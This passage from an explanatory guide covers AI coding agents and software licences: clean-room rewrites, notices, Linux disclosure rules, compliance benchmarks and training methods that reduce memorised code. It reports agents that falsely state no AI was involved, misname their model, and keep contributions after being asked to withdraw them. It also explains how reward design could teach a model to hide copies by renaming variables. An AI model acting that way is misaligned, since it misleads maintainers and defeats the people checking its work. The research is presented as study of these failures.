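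If courts treat rewrites like chardet 7 as independent works, Asahi's move to the GPL won't stop someone from releasing a competent rewrite of its drivers under another licence. The GPL would still cover rewrites that keep enough of the original to count as copies. The same technique works on closed-source programs, since a model can reimplement a program's visible behaviour without access to its source, so companies that welcome rewrites of GPL code may object when someone rewrites their own software.

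chardet was also an unusually easy program to rewrite. It has a narrow task and a large set of test files, and the person directing the work had maintained it for 12 years. Even so, bugs in the compatibility code took weeks to fix. A driver for undocumented hardware would be harder to specify and test, although Prakash notes that it gets easier once somebody has done the difficult first version.

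### When a user asks for a rewrite

Suppose the recipe company asks an agent to rewrite Ruiz's GPL library of kitchen measures so that the company can ship the result in its closed app. The request isn't improper in itself, so the agent shouldn't refuse it automatically. But it should refuse to disguise the origin of her code by paraphrasing, and it should explain that translating the library into another programming language won't remove the GPL.

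The company may not need a rewrite if Ruiz will sell it a separate licence, or if a permissively licensed library does the same job.

If the company still wants a rewrite, the agent has to work without the original. A written instruction isn't enough, as Blanchard found, so whoever sets up the agent should block access with permissions that also apply to its subagents. The block needs to cover:

- the original source, including forks, translations and old versions in the project's git history;
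- copies in folders of installed packages, which are easy to overlook because Python packages usually contain readable source code;
- the original's tests, which are licensed code too;
- web search, code search and any tool connected to GitHub.

The agent can use published standards and the company's own requirements and table of weights. It can also use facts from the user manual, restated in its own words. If it needs to know how the old library behaves, the library should run on a separate system that accepts inputs and returns only outputs.

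When the manual isn't enough, somebody who has read the original can write a specification. A second person should check it for distinctive names, numbers and structure before the agent starts the rewrite in a fresh session. Gemini's punctuation marks show how easily a detail gets through. If the agent has already read Ruiz's code in the current session, it can't do the rewrite there.

The record should include the full transcripts, every version of the specification, and the name and version of the model. It should also list every file and web page that the agent or a subagent opened, and any they were blocked from opening. Someone who didn't take part should compare the structure and text of the new program with those of Ruiz's, and add all the results to the record, including unfavourable ones.

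None of this removes what the model learned in training, so the agent needs to tell the user about it before starting:

> I can write a new converter from your requirements and your own table of weights, without opening Ana Ruiz's code. I may have learned her code in training, though, so I can't promise the result will be independent of it. I'll keep a record of everything I read. I suggest having someone compare the finished code with hers, and asking a lawyer to look at both before you ship it without the GPL.

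If the new library turns out to be independent, the company won't owe Ruiz a notice. It could still mention in the README that her library came first, which would be fair to her and would help anyone who later has to work out where the code came from.

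## Working inside a repository: copied files, dependencies and project rules

Most outside code doesn't need a rewrite. If its licence suits the project, an agent can copy it openly, and then needs to put the notices, the licence text and the record in the right places.

### Porting an Apache-2.0 function into an MIT project

Suppose Ana Ruiz maintains an MIT-licensed Python library for recipes and asks an agent to add a function that rounds an amount to the nearest measuring spoon. The agent finds one in Ladle, an invented JavaScript project under Apache-2.0. The source file begins:

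```javascript
// Copyright 2023 Tomasz Weber
// SPDX-License-Identifier: Apache-2.0
```

Ladle also has a NOTICE file:

```text
Ladle
Copyright 2023 Tomasz Weber
Spoon sizes compiled by the Old Mill Baking Society.
Icons drawn by Priya Nair.
```

The agent should work in this order:

1. Read Ruiz's rules for contributors before copying anything. Some projects accept no outside code, or keep it all in one folder.
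2. Check that the terms fit. An MIT project can include an Apache-2.0 file, but that file stays under Apache-2.0.
3. Put the function in a file of its own, so that nobody has to guess which lines the second licence covers.
4. Keep Weber's header and state what changed.
5. Add the licence text and the relevant credits.
6. Record the source in the commit message.
7. Build the package and check that the licence files are in it, since packaging tools can leave them out.

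The new file, `spoons.py`, is a translation of Weber's code, so it starts with his notice:

```python
# Copyright 2023 Tomasz Weber
# SPDX-License-Identifier: Apache-2.0
#
# Changed in November 2026: translated from JavaScript
# (src/spoons.js in Ladle) and extended to metric amounts.
```

The agent puts the full Apache text in `LICENSES/Apache-2.0.txt`, leaves Ruiz's MIT licence file as it is, and changes the package's licence field to `MIT AND Apache-2.0`. Her library had no NOTICE file, so the agent creates one with Weber's copyright line and the credit to the baking society. It can leave out the credit for the icons, which have nothing to do with rounding. If the agent can't tell whether a credit applies, it should keep it.

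The commit message could read:

```text
Add spoon rounding, ported from Ladle

Source: src/spoons.js in Ladle, commit 4e1b7c2
Author and licence: Tomasz Weber, Apache-2.0
Changes: translated to Python, metric amounts added
Notices: LICENSES/Apache-2.0.txt and NOTICE
An AI agent did the translation. Ana Ruiz reviewed it.
```

None of this can replace the header, because people who install the finished package don't receive the commit history.

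Before starting the port, the agent should tell Ruiz that projects under GPL-2.0 only, such as the Linux kernel, couldn't use the new file. They could have used her library when it was all MIT, but the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers Apache-2.0 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL. She may decide that twenty lines of rounding code aren't worth that restriction.

### Adding a dependency

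An agent can bring in far more outside code by adding one line to a project's list of dependencies. Suppose the recipe company wants its closed-source app to export shopping lists as PDF files. PyMuPDF, a popular Python library, can do this, but its maker offers it under either the Affero GPL or a paid licence. A company shipping a closed-source app would normally have to pay. An agent that only checks whether the tests pass will install PyMuPDF and report success.

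The agent should look up the licence of the exact version before installing it:

> PyMuPDF would work, but it's under the Affero GPL unless you buy a licence. ReportLab's open-source toolkit has a BSD licence and can also produce the list. Shall I add that instead?

It should then check every package the new one depends on, because a permissive package that depends on a GPL one leaves the company with the same problem. These dependencies appear in the project's lock file, which lists each installed package and its version. Tools used only during development, such as a test runner, matter much less because the company doesn't ship them.

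Updates need the same check, because a licence can change between versions, as chardet's did, and the new one may be stricter.

In an open-source project, the licence conflict may affect the project's users instead of its author. If Ruiz's library depended on a GPL package, her own code could stay under MIT. But anyone who shipped the two together would have to follow the GPL, which would surprise users who had picked her library for its MIT licence.

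### Moving files and writing copyright lines

Agents can also lose licence notices when they reorganise files. An agent may "move" a file by rewriting its contents in a new location and deleting the old copy, and drop the header along the way. Using `git mv` avoids this because it doesn't change the contents. The agent should commit the move separately, before editing the file. Git detects moves by comparing files, and by default it treats two files as the same only if at least about half their content matches, so after a heavy edit in the same commit, Git may not connect the file to its earlier history.

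Splitting a file takes more care. If an agent divides one of Weber's files into three, each part that contains his code needs his header. A simple comparison of the notices before and after will catch most losses:

```bash
git grep -hiE "copyright|SPDX-License-Identifier" main | sort > before.txt
git grep -hiE "copyright|SPDX-License-Identifier" HEAD | sort > after.txt
diff before.txt after.txt
```

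A line marked `<` in the result is missing from at least one place where it used to appear, and the agent should be able to explain why. The check won't detect a header that has ended up on the wrong file.

An invented copyright line is harder to spot than a missing one. If every file in a project starts with "Copyright 2019 Bluebell Recipes Ltd", a model is likely to put something similar on the next file it writes. That's acceptable on new code if the company wants it, but it shouldn't replace Weber's copyright line on his function.

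The agent may also find a source file with no copyright line. It shouldn't make one up from a GitHub username and the date of the first commit, since a username may not be the author's name and the author's employer may own the code. Some MIT licence files still have the template's placeholders, `Copyright (c) [year] [fullname]`. The agent should copy the text as it stands, add a comment saying where the code came from, and tell the user about the placeholders.

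### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

Many projects now also have rules about using AI. The Linux kernel had one of the most visible, which it introduced in 2026 and dropped within the year. Contributors who used AI had to add a line to the commit message naming the tool and the model, for example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`.

In July the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed removing the rule. He said that many people didn't follow it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was clear why the project wanted the information. In a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Pinchart (2026) pointed out that separate guidelines still required contributors to disclose AI-generated code.

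Kernel developers tried a compromise first. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change that shortened the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, which removed the advertising. He said at least one maintainer (someone who decides which changes go in) was deleting the tags before accepting changes. Another developer suggested stating what the AI had done, as in `LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which would have given reviewers more information. The shorter tag went into the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* without that addition.

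By October, about 10% of 18,533 commits for the next Linux release carried the AI-use tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), and developers believed that AI use was much more common. Reviewers could therefore infer almost nothing from a missing tag. Antipov (2026) reported on 26 October in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат* that the project had removed the tag requirement from its documentation and from the script that checks contributions.

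Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued during the October debate that developers should understand their code, whatever tools they use. This is a good argument against banning AI, but it is less convincing on licensing, because a developer can understand every line of a function the model memorised without knowing who wrote it. The tag could at least have shown which commits to scan.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) claims that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux an AI wrote, nobody in the US will be able to enforce the GPL on it. That goes too far, because human authors still own decades of kernel code even if a tag is dropped. The post is more convincing about new code, since a record made when the code was written would help authors show which parts are their own.

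The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires all code to be compatible with GPL-2.0-only and to carry the right SPDX licence identifiers. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. If an agent adds the line, it makes a legal promise on someone else's behalf.

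Contributors should still explain substantial AI help. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests saying which tools they used and which parts the tools affected. This explanation now usually goes in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. A few sentences can give more detail than a tag, but cover letters usually stay in the mailing-list archive, so someone tracing a function through the commit history years later may never see them.

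### Projects that ban AI code

Some projects have banned or restricted AI-written code, partly because of licensing. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, banned it in 2025. Its developers reasoned that contributors couldn't credibly sign the Developer Certificate of Origin for code whose copyright and licence status was unclear. NetBSD, an operating system under a permissive licence, has presumed since 2024 that AI-generated code is "tainted" and required written approval for it. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI contributions the same year over copyright, quality and ethics.

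The licensing argument has some force. A signature is supposed to mean that the contributor knows where the code came from, and someone who has accepted forty lines from a model often doesn't. A volunteer project also has no vendor's indemnity. But a ban treats a one-line fix and a copied algorithm alike, and it relies on contributors' honesty, as the kernel's tag did. Contributors determined to use AI can keep quiet about it, which leaves reviewers with less information than a disclosure rule would.

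An agent should follow the ban either way, because the project decides what it accepts. It can still be useful to the user:

> This project doesn't accept AI-written code, so I haven't prepared a contribution. I can fix the bug in your own copy, but that fix shouldn't be submitted to the project. If you'd like to write a fix for the project yourself, I can check whether its policy lets me help you find the cause.

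QEMU's policy, for instance, allowed AI for debugging and research as long as the output stayed out of the contribution.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendations

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free software projects and enforces copyleft licences, took a position between the bans and Torvalds in June 2026. Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* lists 14 practices in order of importance. In the first, the Conservancy supports people who reject AI. In the third, it asks projects not to shun people who use AI, even if the projects reject their code.

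The Conservancy calls full disclosure "a moral imperative". It wants commit logs to record the AI system, its version and what it did, in a form that software can read. This is close to the tag that the kernel project was about to abandon. The Conservancy argues that project leaders can't set a sensible AI policy without knowing how much of their code involved AI. The kernel project's experience suggests that a tag won't provide that information if most people leave it out. An agent could add the tag automatically so that people wouldn't have to remember it, though they could still delete it on purpose.

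The Conservancy also wants contributors to keep their prompts, notes and other records of the session, and to archive them as if they were part of the "Corresponding Source", the GPL's term for the material people need to build and change a program. A reasonable argument for this is that if a developer changes a program by editing a prompt, the next developer needs the prompt too. Records can also help settle disputes about copying, as Blanchard's transcripts did for chardet.

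However, full transcripts can contain passwords, customers' data or private code. If the agent opened Weber's file, the transcript may contain a complete copy of it, so anyone who publishes the transcript has to keep his notice there too. Rerunning the same prompts also probably won't produce the same code. Under the kernel's more practical guidelines, contributors should provide the prompts if there were only a few and a summary if the session was long. A project could publish the summary and keep the full transcript private.

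The Conservancy also says that if a contributor uses an AI tool on a copyleft codebase to produce a change, the change has to be under that project's licence. This is sound advice for an agent, which should never choose its own licence for a contribution. The Conservancy, which exists partly to promote copyleft, calls "Copyleft Everything" the safest approach because every widely used model has learned from copyleft code. But releasing a program under GPL-3.0 wouldn't fix a passage copied from a GPL-2.0-only project, since the two licences are incompatible, and it wouldn't restore a missing notice.

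### RepoComplianceBench

Written rules have an effect only if agents read them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested this with RepoComplianceBench, a set of 106 issues (mostly bug reports) from 49 repositories. They drew the rules from a collection of 455 in 102 open-source communities and sorted them into four types by what the agent must do: refuse to contribute, disclose the AI's help, run required checks, or leave a step to a human.

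Each agent worked in a sandbox and had to fix the issue, commit the change and describe it for the maintainers. The researchers tested OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first gave the agents no help. In other runs, they quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically. When an agent had broken a rule, they also tried sending it one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

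| Rule | No help | Rule quoted at the start | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI help | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse where AI code is banned | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |

Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so a high score on the checks, such as GPT-5.5's 92%, mostly reflects the model's default behaviour.

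Yang and colleagues summarise the first two rows by saying that compliance rose to between 77% and 100% once the agent received the rule. But in their detailed results, quoting a rule at the start barely improved compliance with required checks, which rose only after a correction. GPT-5.3-Codex never got above 60% on disclosure, largely because it often named the wrong company. Both it and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude. In other runs, the agent ticked a box saying that no AI had been involved. These false statements are similar to the invented copyright line. To prevent the false names, Yang and colleagues suggest that the software running the model fill in the name, since it already has a record of which model it is running.

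Bans were the hardest rules to get agents to follow. No agent refused banned work without being prompted. When the researchers quoted the ban to GPT-5.5 at the start, it refused in 3 of 30 runs, which could be due to chance. When they told it about the ban only after it had finished and asked it to withdraw its contribution, it kept the contribution in all 30 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew most often after such a correction, in 7 of 30 runs.

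The zeros in the "no help" column are a little harsh, because the user had asked for a fix and a ban on contributing doesn't stop anyone from fixing their own copy. But the agents also prepared the contribution and kept it after an explicit request to withdraw, which is much harder to defend. Yang and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. They advise projects that are serious about a ban to enforce it outside the agent, with an automatic check that blocks the change or a mandatory human review. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates may be out of date.

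### SWE-CC

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of project rules. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, turns 823 mandatory rules from 12 Python projects into small programs that check an agent's work. The rules cover matters such as test names, documentation and commit messages. Four models, each run in two agent frameworks, attempted 500 tasks based on real issues.

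The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, although most of their fixes worked. They had the address of the project's documentation and an instruction to read it, but only 28.9% of runs tried to fetch it and 12.6% obtained any of the rules. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in a local file, compliance rose by about nine percentage points, so failure to find the rules was only part of the problem.

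Agents did worst on the rules written specifically for AI contributions, following 15% or 21% of them, depending on the framework. With the local file, those rates rose to 27% and 31%. Agents again often omitted disclosure.

The 43.1% is an estimate. The researchers say that 64% of the checking programs only approximate the rule they check, and two human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150. Most of the models were also small and fast, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Neither limitation is likely to account for such a high failure rate, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

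### Licence handling in the two benchmarks

Neither benchmark measures how well agents handle licences. In RepoComplianceBench, an agent could pass a disclosure task by naming its model correctly while leaving Weber's header off a copied function. None of SWE-CC's eight rule categories is licensing, although a broader category could include a rule about licences. Both benchmarks use issues in existing projects, which an agent can usually fix without importing a file or adding a dependency, so it has little opportunity to get a NOTICE file wrong.

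The results do matter for the first step of the port, because Ruiz's rules about outside code would probably be in a contributors' guide, a kind of file these agents rarely opened. Until agents read such files reliably, she would do better to put the rules in the instructions that load automatically and run the header comparison as a check the agent can't skip.

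## Training a model to respect licences and give credit

An automatic check can stop an agent from dropping Ana Ruiz's notice, but fewer mistakes would reach the check if the model copied less and credited more. Developers can encourage this when they choose the training data, when they train the model, when they later reward good behaviour, and whenever the model writes something.

### Selecting code by licence

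The simplest approach is to train only on code with permissive licences. The BigCode project did this with The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models. Version 2 also accepts code with no stated licence, but lets authors opt out.

Filtering training data by repository licence can fail because people copy files between repositories. Suppose Ruiz publishes `measures.py` under the GPL and a stranger copies it into an MIT-licensed recipe app. A filter that checks only the app's licence will include the file in the training data and label it MIT. If Ruiz opts out of training, the stranger's copy may stay in the data.

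In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) collected code from GitHub repositories under the GPL or Affero GPL, then looked for identical files in six public training sets. Of the 514 million training files they checked, 38 million had an identical copy in the copyleft collection.

| Training set | Permissive code only? | Files identical to one in a copyleft repository | Files whose opening comment names a copyleft licence |
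|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | No | 22.8% | 4.6% |

The 38 million files aren't all licence violations, because a GPL project can lawfully include an MIT file, and the study didn't establish which copy came first. But the study counted only identical files, so it missed any copy whose indentation had changed. The last column is harder to excuse, because about two million files in The Stack v1 named a copyleft licence in their opening comment, where a text search could have found them.

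In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for the first copy of files in version 2 of The Stack. Of the dataset's 583 million files, 90 million appeared in more than one project. For 67.41% of those, the earliest project they could find wasn't the one the dataset named. Most of these errors didn't change the type of licence, but 2.9 million files came from projects with restrictive licences although the dataset listed them as permissive or unlicensed.

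That is only about 0.5% of the dataset, but other projects have copied these files, so a model is more likely to memorise them. The count relies on commit dates and each project's main licence, and either can be wrong. A better filter would check the header of each file's earliest known copy, though it would still miss a GPL function pasted into a larger file.

### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated files should make memorisation less likely. Curators can find identical files by comparing hashes, and near-copies with a method such as MinHash.

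Curators should compare the licences on duplicate files before deleting any. If a collection has 300 copies of `measures.py` and the curator keeps one at random, it may be a copy that a stranger put under the MIT licence, and deleting the other 299 removes the evidence that the licences conflict. Even the most heavily deduplicated version of The Stack v2 contained about 286,000 files from projects with restrictive licences.

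### Why permissive data still needs credit

Even if every label is right, a model can still reproduce Ruiz's MIT-licensed function without her copyright notice. Training only on permissive code protects a company from having to release its product under the GPL, but it doesn't ensure that Ruiz gets credit.

If developers kept each file's author, copyright line and licence after training, a match-search tool could look them up. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) tried to teach the model itself where its knowledge came from. The researchers put document identifiers into the pretraining data, then trained the model to cite them. This worked when they also added varied versions of the training material, a technique called data augmentation.

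For code, an identifier could lead to Ruiz's repository, or to the stranger's if that was the copy in the training set. An assistant could at least open the cited file and compare it with the code it wrote. But the study was about citing evidence for what a model knows, so it doesn't show that a model would cite the right source for a copied function.

### Differentially private training

Ordinary training lets an unusual example have a large effect on the model. Differentially private training limits the effect of each one:

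1. Calculate how each example by itself would change the model.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Average the changes and add random noise.
4. Keep a running total of how much the model could reveal about any one example.

The guarantee compares two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one example. For any set *S* of possible trained models:

Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*] + δ

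A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* tested this on six code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 25 Python repositories, with and without the added noise. They gave each model the first half of each of 3,000 short snippets from those repositories and checked whether any of five attempts reproduced the second half, exactly or nearly.

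The models memorised licence text more than anything else. Even the weakest protection, ε = 10, cut this by about 70%, though that figure is rough because only about 21 of the 3,000 snippets were licence text. The same protection almost eliminated memorised import statements, but it reduced memorisation of control-flow code, such as loops and conditions, by only about 20%. It therefore worked best on the text that an author is least likely to mind an assistant repeating.

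The measured loss of coding ability was small. The researchers found no significant difference on 164 general programming problems or on 45 problems taken from the fine-tuning data, though the models became slightly worse at predicting unseen code. With only six models, a statistical test can easily miss a modest loss.

At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, and the evidence for that setting comes from the experiment instead. The guarantee also covers only one training example at a time. If Ruiz's function is in a hundred files, it can influence the model a hundred times, so developers still need to remove duplicates first. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence about code that a model memorised in pretraining.

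Developers can also leave some stretches of text out of the prediction task, so that the model sees them but isn't trained to produce them. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) mentions versions of this method that choose the stretches at random and others that target particular text.

### Unlearning a file

If Ruiz complains after a model's release, the developer may try to make the model forget her file without retraining it from scratch. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, using 100 files from The Stack. They trained a model on the files until it had memorised them, then applied an unlearning method. They then gave the model the first half of each file and measured how closely its continuation resembled the second half.

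Four existing methods reduced the similarity to about 10%, but also cut the model's coding ability by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models refused to write code or produced only line breaks.

The researchers' own method, PROD, does less damage because it changes the model's predictions selectively. Suppose the next token in `measures.py` is Ruiz's weight for a knob of butter, and the model gives these probabilities:

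| Weight in grams | Original prediction | After removing Ruiz's number | After dropping unlikely options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (Ruiz's) | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 12% | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 6% | 30% | 33% |
| 25 | 2% | 10% | 0% |

PROD trains the model towards the last column. The model still learns that a plausible number belongs there, so it keeps its general knowledge of how code works. PROD preserved more coding ability than earlier methods at a similar level of forgetting, and it worked on four models. Of the three kinds of material Jiang and colleagues tested, copyrighted files were still the hardest to make a model forget.

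Unlearning suits an author who wants her code removed from the model, but not one who released a function under the MIT licence and would like people to use it with her name on it. After unlearning, the model can't generate the function for them.

### Rewarding the right response

Even a model that memorises little will sometimes reproduce existing code, and it needs to handle those matches properly. Developers can teach this after the main training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

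The grader needs to know the right answer, so developers could use functions whose authors and licences they have already traced, mix them with ordinary coding tasks, and give the model a match-search tool. The scores might look like this, though the numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| What the assistant does | Points |
|---|---|
| Writes ordinary code without a warning | 1 |
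| Copies distinctive code and gives the right notice | 1 |
| Leaves out code that the user can't lawfully use, and offers an alternative | 1 |
| Warns that distinctive code may be copied, but says it couldn't find the source | 0.5 |
| Adds a needless warning to ordinary code | 0 |
| Refuses to supply code that the user could lawfully use | −1 |
| Copies distinctive code silently | −20 |
| Credits an invented source | −30 |
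| Disguises a copy, for example by renaming its variables | −30 |

Suppose the model does 1,000 tasks, and in 10 of them it reproduces distinctive code that the user could lawfully use with a notice. If it searches carefully, it credits nine of the ten correctly, misses one, and adds needless warnings to 20 pieces of ordinary code. The next table compares these results with those of three less careful approaches.

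| Habit | Points above | If needless warnings also score 1 | If the grader can't recognise renamed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and credit | 959 | 979 | 959 |
| Never mention a source | 790 | 790 | 790 |
| Warn about everything | 5 | **995** | 5 |
| Rename everything | 690 | 690 | **1,000** |

With the original points, the model scores highest by searching carefully. If needless warnings carry no penalty, it scores highest by putting "I couldn't find the source of this code" on every answer. An extreme penalty for silent copying also makes warning on every answer score better than careful searching. At −1,000 points, the one missed copy would bring the careful model's total down to −21, below the 5 points for warning about everything.

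The last column is more worrying, because the model would learn to hide copies from the people checking it. Even a grader that caught only two of the ten renamed copies would prevent this, because copying and renaming would then score 938 and careful searching would again score higher. The grader should compare the output with the known original after replacing all the variable names, and check whether distinctive details such as Ruiz's weights remain.

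The penalty for invented credit determines how sure a model must be before guessing raises its expected score. Under the original points, a model that can't find the source should expect to gain by naming a likely author only if it is more than 98% sure. If a wrong name scored 0, that threshold would fall to 50%, and some authors would get credit for other people's work.

Developers could require the model to search before awarding it the half point for an unknown source. The grader can confirm the search from the log without relying on the model's claim that it searched. Awarding points for every call to the search tool would teach the model to search even for the origin of trivial code such as `n /= 1024`.

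The hardest part is deciding which code counts as distinctive. People would have to label the training tasks, and the model would learn their mistakes too.

Researchers have trained models in some of the skills involved. *OLMoTrace* (2025) cites 2024 work by Chengyu Huang and colleagues, who used rewards to train models to write text with citations. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that counterfactual training makes models better at identifying what they used for an answer. A counterfactual test checks whether the answer would have changed without a particular input. The study wasn't about licences, but this training could help an agent tell whether it based a function on a file it had opened.

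### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding changes how a trained model chooses each token, without retraining it. It combines the strong model that the user wants, which may have memorised protected text, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public domain and openly licensed text. If the strong model gives a token a very high probability and the safe model gives it a low one, the strong model may be reproducing memorised text.

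At each step, the method finds the probabilities closest to the strong model's that stay within a set distance of the safe model's. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *p* is the new set of probabilities and *s* is the safe model's:

D(*p* ‖ *s*) = Σ *p*(x) log(*p*(x) / *s*(x))

If *r* is the strong model's set of probabilities, the solution is a weighted blend:

*p*(x) ∝ *s*(x)^w × *r*(x)^(1 − w)

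The weight *w* is 0 when the strong model is already within the limit, and rises as the limit gets tighter. Here is the butter example again, with made-up probabilities and equal weights:

| Weight in grams | Strong model | Safe model | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (Ruiz's) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| 20 | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Divergence from the safe model | 1.76 | 0 | 0.51 |

With a limit of 0.51, the model produces Ruiz's number half the time instead of nine times out of ten. If the same were true of thirty weights in her table, the chance of reproducing all of them would fall from about 4% to less than one in a billion.

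The user sets a budget for the whole output. Steps where the two models agree use little of it, which leaves more for later steps. The method also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorised, because He and colleagues found that copying tends to begin early.

They tested the method on six pairs of models, using passages from 16 copyrighted novels to measure copying and fluency, and biographies to measure factual accuracy. With a strong model of 70 billion parameters and a safe model of 1.8 billion, they could close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two. At that level of protection, the blend scored up to 4.02 out of 5 for fluency and 0.53 out of 1 for accuracy. The safe model alone scored 3.0 and 0.09, and the best competing method 3.77 and 0.44. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the strong model alone.

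The main experiments didn't include code, although He and colleagues suggest code safety as a future use. They warn that the method can suppress rare facts that only the strong model knows. Code may be a harder test than prose, because the rare fact might be the exact name of a library function, and a slightly different name can stop a program from running.

A training set treated as safe because it is openly licensed can still include Ruiz's MIT function. If both models have memorised it, their predictions agree on every token, and the function comes out in full without her copyright notice. The method also doesn't address text already in the prompt, so it wouldn't stop an agent from copying a file it had just opened.

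*UNBIND* (2026) takes a different approach to the same stage. It steers a model away from code the developer wants to suppress, but only when the model's internal activity resembles its activity on that code. In tests on two code models, it reduced a measure of similarity to that code by 97.3% to 99.1%. The models solved at most two fewer problems on one programming benchmark and six fewer on another. It can suppress only code that somebody has chosen as a target, so it is better suited to handling a list of complaints than to covering the millions of files nobody has complained about.

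### Limits of relying on training

The results for private training, PROD and *UNBIND* come from code models, but they measure only copying and coding ability. CodeIPPrompt, a benchmark for copied code, also tested ways to reduce copying. None of these results shows whether a model will put the right notice in the right file. Anchored Decoding's results are for prose, and the reward table above is only a proposal. A vendor that has reduced memorisation therefore still has to test whether its assistant gives credit.

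Customers may also fine-tune the model after the vendor has tested it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can bring back memorised text that a model had stopped reproducing. Their experiments used books, but the same may happen with code, so a company that fine-tunes a coding model on its own repositories should repeat the vendor's copying tests on the new version and keep a duplicate-detection filter running. Leaving a file out of the training data is safer than suppressing it afterwards, because fine-tuning can't bring back something the model never learned.

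## Auditing the behaviour

A customer can't tell from a vendor's promises whether an assistant will keep Ana Ruiz's notice, so somebody has to test it. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark to test whether a model can name the licence of code it has copied. The models it tested are now out of date. A new audit can still reuse parts of its method but needs to avoid some of its mistakes.

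### A measurable standard for copying

Xu and colleagues first needed a rule for distinguishing copied code from code that is similar by coincidence. Courts ask whether two works are strikingly similar, but they don't set a numerical threshold. The researchers looked for one using WizardCoder, a coding model with public training data.

1. They took 10,000 Python functions from the training data and another 10,000 from copyleft repositories outside it. They used MinHash to remove any "unseen" function that resembled one in the training data.
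2. They gave the model the start of each function, including its name, its inputs and a description of its purpose, and had the model write the rest.
3. They compared each result with the original on three measures of text similarity and kept the highest score.

Similarity alone didn't separate the two groups, because the model occasionally reproduced an unseen function exactly. But it rarely came close to an unseen function that was long or complicated, and it rarely wrote the same comments. Xu and colleagues therefore called a match strikingly similar only if it met four conditions:

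- the original function's body has more than 10 lines;
- its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in the code plus one, is above 3;
- the text similarity is above 0.6, where 1 means identical;
- at least one comment is the same in both versions.

Twenty-four results for seen functions met all four conditions, and none for unseen functions did. The researchers repeated the test on 20,000 new functions with WizardCoder and a second model and found 33 more matches, all from seen functions. Five developers and three software lawyers looked at the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32.

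The reviewers saw only pairs that the rule had flagged, so their verdict is good evidence that flagged code is copied, but it doesn't show how many copies the rule misses. Xu and colleagues accept that it may miss many. The body of Ruiz's parish newsletter function has seven lines, so the rule wouldn't flag even a perfect copy. Her `measures.py` is long enough, but if most of it is a table of weights, it may contain too few decisions. The rule also misses a copy if the assistant deletes its comments.

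### 4,187 functions and 14 models

To build the benchmark, Xu and colleagues searched an archive of public code for widely copied Python files with a licence in the header. They ended up with 4,187 functions, 3,073 under permissive licences and 1,114 under copyleft. They gave each model the start of each function, and if its completion was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model which licence applied.

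The table shows seven of the 14 models. The last column is the researchers' overall score, LiCo, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Matches | Permissive licences named correctly | Copyleft licences named correctly | LiCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% | 2 of 5 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% | 0 of 6 | 0.385 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% | 0 of 4 | 0.360 |
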